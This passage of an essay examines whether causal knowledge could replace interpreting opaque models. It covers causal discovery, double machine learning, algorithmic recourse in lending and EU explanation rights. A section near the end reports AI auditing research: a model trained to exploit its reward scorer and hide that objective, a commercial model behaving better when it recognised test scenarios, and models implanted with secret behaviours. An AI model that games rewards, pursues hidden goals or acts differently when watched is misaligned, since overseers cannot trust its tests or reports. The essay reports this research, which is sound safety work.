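Hidden common causes make the problem worse. For example, 30% of people might have an unrecorded trait that leads them to live near the hazard and makes 20% of them ill, while the hazard itself is harmless. The records would look the same, but removing the hazard would prevent no disease. Someone who plans to intervene has to choose between such causal graphs, but Loftus (2024) points out in *The Causal Revolution Needs Scientific Pragmatism* that someone who only wants to predict one variable from another doesn't, because the same predictor may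 work equally well whichever graph is true.

Bareinboim and colleagues' causal hierarchy theorem shows that the example is typical. For almost any SCM, there are others that predict the same observations but a different effect for some intervention. (The exceptions would have probability zero if one picked an SCM at random.) So researchers cannot determine all the effects from purely observational data, however much they have, unless they add assumptions about the causes.

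Causal discovery algorithms add such assumptions. The PC algorithm, by Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, is a standard example:

1. Link every pair of variables.
2. Remove the link between two variables if they are unrelated once some set of other variables is held fixed.
3. Find each case where two unlinked variables share a neighbour. If the neighbour was not in the set that separated them, point both arrows at it.
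4. Add any further arrows that follow from these without creating a loop or a new pair of arrows like those in step 3.

On the records above, the algorithm removes the link between exposure and test result because the two are independent given disease. It then stops with two links and no arrows, which represent the three graphs in the table.

Even this modest result depends on several assumptions. The true graph must have no loops, and no hidden variable may influence two of the recorded ones, though some variants allow hidden causes and return vaguer graphs. There must be enough data to tell which variables are unrelated. The algorithm also assumes "faithfulness", meaning that variables are never unrelated just because effects cancel out. If the hazard made 10% of people ill and protected another 10%, exposure and disease would be unrelated in the records, and the algorithm would remove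 a real cause. Other methods can find the direction of an arrow by making assumptions about the mechanisms, for instance that effects are linear and the noise does not follow a bell curve.

Experiments are a better way to choose between the graphs. A trial that removed the hazard for randomly chosen people would show whether it causes disease. But no trial of these three variables can answer the counterfactual question about the exposed patient who fell ill, so a full causal model requires assumptions about mechanisms even if every experiment is possible.

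### Discovery methods on real data

Researchers rarely know the true causal graph behind real data, so they can't easily tell how well discovery algorithms work in practice. Philippe Brouillard and colleagues reviewed the recent literature in *The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data* (2025) and found that real applications remain limited and most evaluations use simple synthetic data.

Good results on synthetic data can be misleading. In 2021, Alexander Reisach and colleagues found that in common simulations, the variables' variance increases along the causal order. Sorting the variables by variance did about as well as some well-known causal discovery algorithms, which did much worse once the variables were put on a common scale.

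CausalBench, which Mathieu Chevalley and colleagues published in 2025, is one of the largest tests on real data. It uses measurements of gene activity in more than 200,000 single cells, many of them from experiments that suppressed one gene at a time. Existing algorithms that used data from these experiments did no better than those that used only undisturbed cells, although such experiments should in principle help a great deal, and do improve results on synthetic data. Many of the algorithms also scaled poorly to so many genes. Methods from a later public competition did better.

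Gene networks are a hard case because they contain loops and many unmeasured influences. CausalBench has to score the algorithms indirectly because nobody knows the true network. In 2025, Juan Gamella and colleagues instead built two small devices, a wind tunnel and a light tunnel, whose causal graphs they know from the physics. Researchers have to build machines to get a real test case, which suggests the field is far from recovering the full causal model of a disease.

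### Opaque predictors in causal estimates

Researchers often want to know a single effect rather than a whole graph, and they rely on their knowledge of the subject to decide which variables might distort it. Black-box predictors are already useful for this. Let $D$ be a treatment, $Y$ the outcome, and $X$ all the variables that might influence both. Suppose that

$$Y = \theta D + g(X) + \varepsilon, \qquad D = m(X) + \eta,$$

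where $\varepsilon$ and $\eta$ are noise. The researcher wants the effect $\theta$. The functions $g$ and $m$ may be very complicated, and statisticians call them "nuisance" functions because nobody wants to know them for their own sake. A method called double machine learning, or double ML, leaves them to black boxes:

1. Train a model to predict the treatment from $X$.
2. Train another to predict the outcome from $X$.
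3. Subtract the predictions from the actual values, and estimate how the remaining variation in the outcome depends on the remaining variation in the treatment.

The last step removes whatever $X$ can account for, so what is left of the treatment varies for reasons unrelated to $X$. With $\hat m$ and $\hat \ell$ for the two predictors, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum (D-\hat m(X))(Y-\hat \ell(X))}{\sum (D-\hat m(X))^2}.$$

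The method tolerates imperfect predictors. If the first is off by $a(X)$ and the second by $b(X)$, then in a large sample the estimate approaches

$$\frac{\theta\,\text{Var}(\eta) + E[a(X)b(X)]}{\text{Var}(\eta) + E[a(X)^2]}.$$

Each error appears only multiplied by itself or by the other. If $\text{Var}(\eta)$ is 1 and both predictors are off by 0.1, a treatment with no effect appears to have an effect of just under 0.01. (Researchers train the predictors on one part of the data and apply them to another, so that the errors are unrelated to the noise.)

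This works without anyone interpreting either predictor, as long as both are accurate and $X$ contains the right variables. So double ML supports the claim that prediction helps people gain causal knowledge, but not the claim that interpretability does.

Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, show where double ML works and where it fails. They simulated 10,000 customers who decide whether to renew a subscription, so they knew every true effect. Advertising has no effect in the simulation, but the company spends more on customers who use the product heavily or have just upgraded, and these customers also renew more often. An ordinary predictor therefore gives higher scores to customers with more ad spending. Double ML correctly finds no evidence of an effect (p = 0.85).

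Discounts slightly increase renewals in the simulation, but sales staff give the largest discounts to customers who need the product least. Because no recorded variable measures need, double ML estimated a large negative effect, and better predictive models would not have helped. To estimate the effect correctly, the company would have to find a way to measure need or give some discounts at random.

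Even a correct estimate of an effect is only a small part of a causal model. In *When thinking about causal inference, mechanistic or process models are important*, Gelman (2025) recalls learning from the statistician Donald Rubin in 1985 that a randomised experiment can measure an effect without any account of the mechanism. He still thinks this is right, but now believes that such estimates are rarely useful on their own. Effects tend to be small, so data without a model seldom give a precise estimate. People also want to apply the result to a different population and know how the effect varies. Once they have found an effect, they want to understand its mechanism.

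A reader of Gelman's post gives the example of trials of cholesterol-lowering drugs. If the trials had counted only deaths and heart attacks, doctors would know that the drugs work on average, but not that the benefit depends on how far cholesterol falls. Doctors now use that knowledge to decide whether to raise a dose or add a second drug. Causal estimation can thus produce its own black box, in which people know that a treatment works but not how. Gelman still sees a use for these estimates in screening, where researchers look for clear effects to study in more detail.

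### What interpreting a predictor can reveal about causes

Interpretability methods were not designed to find causes, but one of the most popular turns out to use a formula from causal inference. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, examine the partial dependence plot, which shows how a predictor's average output changes with some of its inputs. Let $g$ be the predictor, $X_S$ the inputs of interest and $X_C$ all the others. The plot shows

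$$g_S(x_S) = \int g(x_S, x_C)\, dP(x_C).$$

One sets $X_S$ to the same value for everybody, leaves each person's other inputs alone, and averages the predictions. Pearl's back-door adjustment, which gives the effect of an intervention, is

$$E[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = \int E[Y \mid X_S = x_S, X_C = x_C]\, dP(x_C).$$

If the predictor has learned the true average outcome for each combination of inputs, the two right-hand sides are identical. The back-door formula is valid only if $X_C$ contains no effects of $X_S$ and blocks every back-door path, which is a path between $X_S$ and $Y$ that starts with an arrow into $X_S$. Roughly, the other inputs must account for all the common causes of $X_S$ and $Y$.

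Zhao and Hastie conclude that a causal reading of a black box requires a good predictive model, enough knowledge of the causal graph to ensure that the back-door condition holds, and a visualisation tool such as the partial dependence plot. Knowledge of the graph must come from a source other than the predictive model.

The hospital's predictor fails the second requirement. It estimates the risk of disease from exposure and test result, and the test result is an effect of exposure. Its partial dependence plots describe the predictor correctly but don't show the causal effects on disease. The plot for exposure rises from 6.1% for the unexposed to 14.4% for the exposed, a difference of 8.3 percentage points, while the true effect is 15 points. The plot for the test result rises from 1.2% to 43.3%, although changing a test result has no effect on whether someone has the disease.

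When the condition is plausible, the plots can suggest something new. Zhao and Hastie trained three kinds of black box on house prices in 506 areas around Boston, assuming that air pollution does not influence the other inputs. The plots suggest that pollution hardly affects prices until it reaches a fairly high level, when prices drop. The economists who collected the data had assumed a smooth relationship. An unmeasured variable might explain the drop, so Zhao and Hastie don't claim to have refuted the economists. They say such plots can suggest hypotheses but should not replace an experiment or a carefully designed observational study. In another of their examples, three black boxes gave conflicting results on whether slower acceleration makes a car use more or less fuel, though the estimated effect was small in all three.

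Interpretation can also lead people to a cause that nobody recorded. Dillon and colleagues applied SHAP, a feature attribution method, to their renewal predictor and found that customers who report more bugs appear more likely to renew. In the simulation, reporting a bug has no effect on renewal and encountering one reduces it. The pattern arises because customers who need the product use it more, so they run into more bugs and report them. In Dillon and colleagues' account, the analysts learn this by asking colleagues in the business about the strange result. The predictor was fine for forecasting revenue, but it would have been a mistake to conclude from the SHAP result that adding bugs would increase renewals.

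The pneumonia case worked the same way. One of Caruana and colleagues' models used readable rules, so people could see that it gave asthma patients a low risk and trace this to the intensive care they usually receive. If the data had recorded each patient's treatment, even a simple model would have learned that asthma is dangerous without intensive care. The model also forecasts risk under existing practice, so its high scores identify patients who might benefit from more aggressive treatment.

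In both cases people noticed the problem because they already knew that bugs don't please customers and that asthma doesn't protect the lungs. The finding that advertising increases renewals was just as false, but Dillon and colleagues point out that it seems plausible, so a company might have discovered the mistake only after spending money on advertising. Interpretation is therefore least reliable as a guide to causes where people know least about them. It seems to work best for finding gaps in causal knowledge that is already fairly good.

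### When a predictor can answer counterfactual questions

Some questions about a predictor cannot be answered without causal knowledge of the world. In *From Black-box to Causal-box*, Hwang, Pan and Bareinboim (2025) consider a network that rates the attractiveness of faces in photographs, and ask how it would have rated a person if they had smiled. To answer this, we need to know how the photograph would have looked, since smiling also raises the cheekbones and changes much else, and we could not learn that even from complete knowledge of the network's weights.

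Hwang and colleagues call a class of models "causally interpretable" with respect to a question if any two models in the class that agree on all the observations also agree on the answer. They prove that models that take the raw image as input never meet this condition for questions of this kind. For models that use labelled features such as "smiling" or "high cheekbones", there is an exact criterion. Let $W$ be the features that the question changes and $T$ the features that the model uses. The model is causally interpretable if and only if

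$$T \subseteq W \cup ND(W),$$

where $ND(W)$ contains the features that are not effects of anything in $W$. A model that uses smiling and gender can answer the question about smiling, and one that also uses cheekbones cannot. To apply the criterion, Hwang and colleagues need to know only what smiling affects, not the whole causal graph.

The model has to ignore informative features, which can make its predictions less accurate. Hwang and colleagues prove that using more features can only reduce the set of questions a model can answer, and that for any list of questions there is a single largest set of features a model can use and still answer them. They give no general figure for the loss of accuracy, which depends on the data. In an experiment with images of coloured digits under a bar, the model that used digit, colour and bar made the most accurate predictions but gave poor estimates of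 what would happen if the digit changed, because the digit affects the bar. Dropping the bar made the estimates accurate but the predictions worse.

The hospital's predictor gives an exposed patient who tests positive a score of 69.2%. Without the exposure, her score would have been 32.1% if the test had still come out positive and 0.6% if it had not. The chance that it would still have been positive is 48% on the original account of who falls ill, and 29% on the alternative in which the hazard protects some people. We cannot tell which account is correct from any data on the three variables. If the hospital drops the test from the predictor, her score without the exposure would be 5% on either account, but the predictor's average squared error rises from 0.047 to 0.081.

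Someone with the full causal model would not face this trade-off, because the model includes the shares of each type of person and so determines the answer with the test included. The conflict between accuracy and interpretability that Hwang and colleagues describe therefore results from incomplete causal knowledge. They also define "interpretable" narrowly. A neural network that used only smiling and gender would count as interpretable even if nobody could understand how it worked. Their experiment on real photographs of celebrities is weak evidence, because nobody can observe the right answer and they judge the results by whether they match the common-sense view that smiling makes people more attractive.

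### Agents that must have learned a causal model

Opaque systems may contain causal knowledge that nobody put there. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt study an agent that makes a decision to maximize a known payoff while someone else intervenes on its environment. They prove that if the agent decides optimally under a large enough range of interventions, its decisions determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that influence the payoff. If its decisions are only nearly optimal, they determine an approximate causal model, which becomes more accurate as the decisions get closer to optimal.

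A simplified example shows how we can infer causes from an agent's decisions without looking inside the agent. Suppose a hospital agent reserves a bed whenever the chance of illness exceeds 30%. We tell it that nobody is exposed, and that we will also make a randomly chosen share $q$ of people ill. If the disease rate without exposure is 5%, the chance of illness is $q + (1-q) \times 5\%$, so a good agent starts reserving beds when $q$ passes 26.3%. If we instead tell it that everyone is exposed, it starts at 12.5%. From these two switching points we can calculate disease rates of 5% without exposure and 20% with it, and conclude that exposure causes disease.

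The theorem's conditions are demanding:

- The agent must know which intervention has taken place.
- It must do well under interventions on every variable that matters to the payoff, and under mixtures of them.
- Its decision must not influence those variables, as reserving a bed does not influence who is ill.
- The best decision must depend on the state of the environment. An agent that should always do the same thing reveals nothing.

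The decisions reveal a graph with probabilities, which is not enough to answer counterfactual questions. Loftus takes the theorem to imply that anyone who wants a predictor to stay accurate across a variety of settings must, in a sense, care about causality. This is fair if the settings vary enough. Nastl and Hardt's predictors carried over to new groups of people without favouring causal inputs, but those groups differed far less than the theorem requires.

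In a 2025 follow-up, *General Agents Need World Models*, Richens, Everitt and two colleagues drop the requirement that the decision does not affect the environment. They prove that any agent that reliably enough achieves a sufficiently wide range of goals over many steps must have learned a model of what its actions do. The longer the goals the agent can achieve, the more accurate the model one can extract from its behaviour. An agent that cares only about the next step need not have such a model. The proof assumes that the agent sees the complete state of its environment, that the rules don't change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The proof yields a model of how actions change the state as a whole, not a graph of how variables within the state affect one another.

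These theorems make it more plausible that people could learn about causes by studying a capable black box, but they don't show how the agent got its knowledge. An agent that can handle every intervention on a disease has presumably seen many such interventions or learned from people who have, so it can't replace the experiments. Both proofs use only the agent's behaviour, so they don't show that anyone needs to examine its internals, though doing so might be quicker than testing it under thousands of interventions.

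### A temporary aid or a lasting part of discovery

For a fixed set of variables, interpreting predictors becomes less useful for learning about the world as causal knowledge grows. A plot of the hospital's predictor might alert someone to the hazard, but a person who already has the full causal model would learn nothing from it. Predictors are also not always necessary to gain causal knowledge. Epidemiologists established that smoking causes lung cancer long before anyone could have trained a neural network on the question.

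If interpretability is only a temporary aid, it makes sense to work directly on what will replace it. Karimi wants the field to do this by treating explanation as causal discovery and the true SCM as the standard. Loftus also wants researchers to use causal models much more, but he thinks that insisting on correct ones, which he calls scientific perfectionism, is part of what holds them back. He regards a causal model as a tool for a purpose. Physicists know that classical mechanics is false, but the designer of a self-driving car can use it because the car will never approach the speed of light.

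Loftus argues that reviewers often penalise causal models for stating their assumptions but don't criticise predictive models, even though people draw causal conclusions from those too. He cites a survey of observational studies published in leading medical journals in 2010, in which 56% recommended a medical practice and only 14% of those called for a randomised trial to confirm the result. An explicit causal model can at least be tested by experiment. If changing $X$ leaves $Y$ the same, that is evidence against the claim that $X$ causes $Y$, but not against a model that merely predicts $Y$ from $X$.

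Loftus's advice seems more practical, given how discovery algorithms perform on real data. Karimi's ideal still defines what an approximate model approximates, but a hospital can't use it to work out which of the model's errors matter. The two views also differ on how long interpretability will be needed. If people will always work with partial causal models chosen for a purpose, their models will always leave out some patterns in the data, and a predictor may pick these up.

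Broadbent and Grote (*Can Robots Do Epidemiology?*, 2022) go further and argue against requiring machine learning to be causal at all. Some epidemiologists would confine machine learning to computing quantities within a causal study, as in double ML. Broadbent and Grote contrast this with a DeepMind model that predicts acute kidney injury in hospital patients. Its developers kept any variable that improved the predictions, whether or not it was a cause, and aimed to build a working tool rather than test a hypothesis.

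One objection is that public health is about interventions, and predicting their results requires causal knowledge. Broadbent and Grote consider four reasons for a rule against making such predictions without it. The first is that any claim about the result of an intervention is causal by definition, but then a model's correct predictions would count as causal claims, and the rule would not exclude them. The second is that there is an underlying causal reality, but philosophers disagree about whether there is one. The third is that predictions without causal reasoning are unjustified, which is a reason for caution but not for refusing to find out whether they succeed. The fourth is that looking for causes is the only practical way to find good interventions. Broadbent and Grote reply that this may often be true, but it doesn't justify a rule for every case.

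This is a good argument against a ban, but it gives little reason to expect that unconstrained models will predict the results of interventions well. Acting on the renewal predictor, for example, would have meant adding more bugs. If a health authority tested a model's recommendation in a trial before adopting it, as it surely should, the trial would itself be a causal inference, though it would leave the mechanism unknown.

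Broadbent and Grote's positive argument is more important here. Formal causal methods require researchers to choose their variables before they look for relationships between them. In a field like the study of obesity, the existing variables may be the wrong ones. "Obesity" might cover several conditions with different causes, and it is both a cause and an effect of things like lack of exercise, so it is hard to represent in a graph without loops. A neural network isn't limited to existing categories and may group cases in ways that predict better. Broadbent and Grote mention networks that found unfamiliar associations between features of the retina and the risk of heart disease. But they admit that they could find no application of this kind of machine learning to a classic problem of observational epidemiology, so the promise of new concepts for public health is still speculative.

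They also accept that a new scientific concept would not come straight out of the network. Someone would have to interpret what the network had learned, describe it, and test it by ordinary methods. The grandmasters who learned from AlphaZero's games show that people can sometimes gain from such interpretation. Helping to find new concepts is a more lasting role for interpretability than suggesting causal links between known variables, because a full causal model of today's variables would not show whether they were the right ones. It is hard to see how anyone could know that no better ones remained.

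## Reasons to interpret a model that do not depend on knowledge of the world

People interpret models to learn about the world, but also to understand the decisions models make about them. Suppose a bank's model rejects a woman's loan application. Knowing what would cause her to default, such as losing her job, would not by itself explain the rejection, which was caused by the data in her application and the way the model uses them.

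### One applicant and two lenders

Suppose she earns $75,000 a year and has $25,000 in the bank. Her figures and the first lender's rule come from Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*. That lender approves a loan if

$$\text{salary} + 5 \times \text{balance} \ge 225{,}000.$$

The applicant's total is 200,000, so the first lender refuses her. A second lender might require salary plus twice the balance to reach 120,000. Her total there is 125,000, so she gets the loan. Her chance of repaying, and the reasons for it, are the same in both cases. A full causal model of default would therefore not show why the first lender refused her, because that depends on the lender's rule.

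If the first lender's score matches the true probability of default, one could calculate the applicant's score from the causal model of default. But one would first have to find out that they match, which is a fact about the lender's model. One would also have to know how much risk the lender accepts.

Changing an input can change the model's output without changing the outcome it predicts, as with the test result in the hospital's predictor. If the applicant's brother lends her $5,000 to leave in her account for a week, the first lender approves her loan, though she is no more likely to repay it than before.

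Baron adopts three goals that Sandra Wachter and colleagues proposed for explaining automated decisions: helping people understand why a decision was reached, giving them grounds to contest it, and showing them what they could change to get a different one. The lender has to explain its own model to meet the first two goals, and the third also requires knowledge of the world.

### Advice on how to get a different decision

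Algorithmic recourse is the study of what a person can do to reverse an unfavourable automated decision. The simplest approach is to offer a counterfactual explanation as advice. The first lender would have approved our applicant if her salary had been $100,000 or her balance had been $30,000, so it tells her to aim for one of these.

Karimi and colleagues object that such advice ignores how a person's features influence one another. In their example, people save 30% of their salary:

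$$\text{balance} = 0.3 \times \text{salary} + U.$$

Her background factor $U$ is $25,000 − $22,500 = $2,500. If her salary rises to $85,000, her balance rises to $28,000, and her total is exactly 225,000. The original advice was to get a raise of $25,000, when $10,000 was enough.

Ignoring these relations can also produce advice that fails. Suppose instead that better-paid jobs are in an expensive city, so her balance falls by 10 cents for every extra dollar of salary. If she follows the advice and moves there to earn $100,000, her balance drops to $22,500. Her total is then 212,500, and the lender refuses her again.

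| Effect of an extra dollar of salary on her balance | What she does | New salary | New balance | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cents more | Raises salary as advised | $100,000 | $32,500 | 262,500 | Approved |
| 30 cents more | Raises salary by $10,000 | $85,000 | $28,000 | 225,000 | Approved |
| 10 cents less | Raises salary as advised | $100,000 | $22,500 | 212,500 | Refused |
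| 10 cents less | Raises salary by $50,000 | $125,000 | $20,000 | 225,000 | Approved |
| Either | Raises balance as advised | $75,000 | $30,000 | 225,000 | Approved |

If her balance fell by more than 20 cents per dollar, every raise would lower her total. The advice about her balance works in both versions because her balance does not affect her salary. Karimi and colleagues prove more generally that changing only the features named in such advice is guaranteed to produce the described profile only if those features influence no others. Otherwise the advice may still work, as in the top row, but by luck.

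They propose to search for the cheapest action instead. Write $h$ for the lender's rule, $x$ for the applicant's present features and $x_A$ for the features she would have after taking action $A$. The best advice is

$$A^* = \arg\min_A\ \text{cost}(A; x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(x_A) = \text{approve}.$$

To find $x_A$, one needs the causal model of the applicant's features, and to evaluate $h$, one needs the lender's rule. A calculation that lacks either can't give reliable advice. (It also assumes that the lender will still be using the same rule when she reapplies.)

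In practice, the causal model is often uncertain. *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) summarises a later method by Karimi and co-workers that averages over several possible versions of the mechanisms. On synthetic data, this method gave more reliable recommendations than methods that use only one version.

The causal graph may also be uncertain. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026) describes a mortgage applicant whose data fit two graphs equally well, one in which savings reduce debt and one in which debt prevents saving. The easiest action according to each graph leads to a refusal if the other graph is true. A slightly harder action, which changes both savings and debt directly, succeeds under either graph.

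An action that succeeds under every candidate graph doesn't always exist. In one of their simulations, with 20 features and 1,000 applicants, a method that looked for such actions found advice for 341 people, and the advice worked for 251 of them. When they relaxed the requirement, 436 people got advice, but it worked for only 184. Someone with the full causal model would know which graph was true and could avoid this trade-off. Better causal knowledge of applicants therefore makes recourse much more reliable, but it doesn't replace knowing the lender's rule.

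### Legal rights to an explanation

In the European Union, people have a legal right to some explanations of this kind. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit standing insufficient. According to the law blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was in fact good. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) by failing to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". Another court then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what the company had to provide.

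The court answered in February 2025, in case C-203/22. According to the press release, CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because that is neither concise nor intelligible. If the company thinks the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which weighs the interests on both sides.

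Even a perfectly accurate description of what makes people default would not satisfy this ruling, because the customer is entitled to know what Dun & Bradstreet did with her data. The point about handing over the algorithm resembles the earlier finding that people can know every weight of a network and still not understand it. But the ruling doesn't require lenders to give good advice. A lender could truthfully tell our applicant that it would have approved someone with a salary of $100,000, and she might still move to the expensive city in vain.

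Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* adds a separate right to an explanation. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of the high-risk AI systems in the Act's Annex III, except those in one category. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that a person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, that person can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the uses in Annex III.

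The date this right takes effect is less clear. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives the original date, 2 August 2026, and the Future of Privacy Forum's guide *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms that the Act became generally applicable that day. But in July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the AI Omnibus. The final text from the Council of the EU (2026) postpones the rules for classifying Annex III systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027, but does not postpone Article 86. So the right formally applies already, but people may be unable to rely on it before December 2027 because it depends on that classification. The GDPR right does not.

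### Why institutions might owe explanations

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that the right to an explanation has a moral basis. People can't easily avoid dealing with employers, lenders and welfare offices, which make important decisions about them according to rules. They therefore have a strong interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent their own interests to these institutions. To do this, they need to know the rules in advance so that they can plan, and to know afterwards how an institution applied them so that they can object to mistakes and unfair treatment. They can do neither if the decision is opaque, so institutions owe them explanations, at least where providing these is not too burdensome.

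The Austrian customer's case illustrates this. If her score was good, something probably went wrong between the score and the refusal, and she could hardly argue about it without knowing what the company had done. She would have had the same problem even if Dun & Bradstreet had known all the causes of default.

Vredenburgh argues that people have a claim to understand decisions. This does not quite establish a need for interpretability methods, because an institution could meet the claim by using a simple published rule.

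### Systems that write, plan and act

The model in the loan example estimates something about the world, so a causal model could conceivably replace it. This is harder to imagine for a general AI system, which may draft a contract, fix a program or carry out a long series of actions on a computer, because it doesn't estimate any single variable. People want to know what it is trying to achieve and whether it will behave as well in new situations as it did in tests.

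Several AI companies hope that interpretability can help answer these questions. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei compared it to a brain scan that could reveal problems such as a tendency to deceive. His goal was for it to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he described its use in auditing new models before release.

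In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could find a model's hidden aim. They trained a language model to exploit known flaws in the automated scorer used in its training. For example, the scorer supposedly gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so the model put chocolate in recipes where it did not belong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim. Three teams had its weights and training data, and all three found the aim, in part by using sparse autoencoders to look for relevant features. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find the aim. But that team also lacked the training data, which helped the others a lot, so the comparison doesn't show how much of their success came from interpretability.

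Interpretability has also contributed to audits of commercial models. Anthropic's September 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes internal features that were active in artificial test scenarios. Suppressing them made the model misbehave somewhat more often in some tests. Its behaviour in those tests had therefore looked slightly better than it should have, and the auditors could not easily have measured this from the outputs alone. OpenAI researchers reported in June 2025 that training a model on bad answers in one narrow area could make it misbehave much more widely, and they traced much of this to a feature associated with toxic characters. Strengthening or weakening the feature changed how often the model misbehaved.

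Other results have been disappointing. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders were worse than linear probes at recognising unfamiliar kinds of harmful requests. Linear probes are much simpler, but they are also trained on a network's internal activity, so the result is evidence against one method of interpreting networks, not against interpretability in general. The team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority, and by the end of the year it had largely moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on specific safety problems where it could measure progress.

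*AuditBench* (2026), by Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues, is a broader test consisting of 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty. An automated investigator tried to identify the behaviours with different sets of tools. Tools that examined a model's internals sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that only sent the model varied prompts and analysed its answers. Implanted behaviours may be easier or harder to detect than ones that arise by accident, so it is unclear how well these results apply to ordinary models.

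These results fall well short of reliable detection. Interpretability has found things in models that people wanted to know, but it has not clearly done better than careful black-box testing where researchers have compared the two. That is a reason to doubt the current methods, but it does not reduce the need for some way to find out what these systems will do. Learning more about the causes of events outside the model could not meet that need.

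### The reply that one would need no opaque model

A defender of the replacement argument can answer that these are reasons to interpret opaque models that people are using, and that with full causal knowledge they would stop using them. A lender that knew exactly how default arises could calculate each applicant's probability of default, $p$, and publish its decision rule. Suppose it earns $1,000 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $6,000 on one that she doesn't. It should lend if

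$$(1-p) \times 1{,}000 > p \times 6{,}000,$$

that is, if $p$ is below about 14.3%. It could then tell a refused applicant that her risk is 18% and show her the calculation. It could also use the same causal model to work out what she should do about it. She would have everything that Vredenburgh asks for, and nobody would have to interpret a black box.

This is a good reply for lending. Cynthia Rudin would reach much the same end without perfect causal knowledge, by having people use models that are readable as built. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants were supposed to train a black box on home-loan data and then explain it. As Rudin and Joanna Radin recount in *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* (2019), Rudin's team instead submitted a readable model made up of small scores for groups of related factors. It was about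 as accurate as the black boxes the team had tried.

Rudin also suggests a rule against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs equally well. A milder version would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. A major advantage of her approach is that lenders can adopt it now. It also makes errors easier to catch, since an applicant can check a handful of inputs more easily than 130.

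But a readable model provides less than the defender's open rule. The first lender's rule is as readable as a rule can be, yet our applicant followed advice drawn from it and moved to an expensive city for nothing. Readability meets Wachter and colleagues' first two goals, but the third still depends on causal knowledge of the applicants.

### What an open rule would still require

The open rule contains more than causal knowledge, because the 14.3% limit depends on what the lender counts as a gain or a loss. A public lender might add $2,000 for the benefit of a successful loan to the borrower. It should then lend whenever

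$$(1-p) \times 3{,}000 > p \times 6{,}000,$$

or when $p$ is below 33.3%. An applicant with a risk of 18% gets a loan from this lender and a refusal from the other, though both have the same causal model. To explain the refusal, the lender has to mention its aims as well as her risk. As with the earlier cases of fairness and competing objectives, causal knowledge doesn't settle the choice, but a lender can publish its aims without using an opaque model.

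Someone also has to verify that the system in use follows the published rule. If the system performs the calculation directly, an auditor can repeat it for any applicant without interpreting the system. Verification is harder if exact calculation is too slow and the lender has trained a neural network to approximate it. If an auditor checks 10,000 randomly chosen applications and finds no errors, the network could still be wrong in about 300 cases per million. The errors might be concentrated in one small group of people, whom a random check would mostly miss. Looking inside the network might reveal this, but so might a deliberate search for failures, like the one that found weaknesses in the Go program KataGo.

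The reply is least convincing for language models. A full causal model of how people come to write what they write would, in principle, give the probability of every next word, which is what a language model first learns to predict. But nobody has such a causal model, and it would have to include so much about people and their surroundings that it would almost certainly be too slow to use. It would also cover only part of what a language model does, because developers train the language model further to be helpful and to refuse certain requests. The right answer then depends on what the developers want, which can't be determined by predicting what people would write. Until someone can write a rule that people can inspect for a task like drafting a contract, people who want a machine to do the task will use an opaque model and have reason to ask what it is doing.
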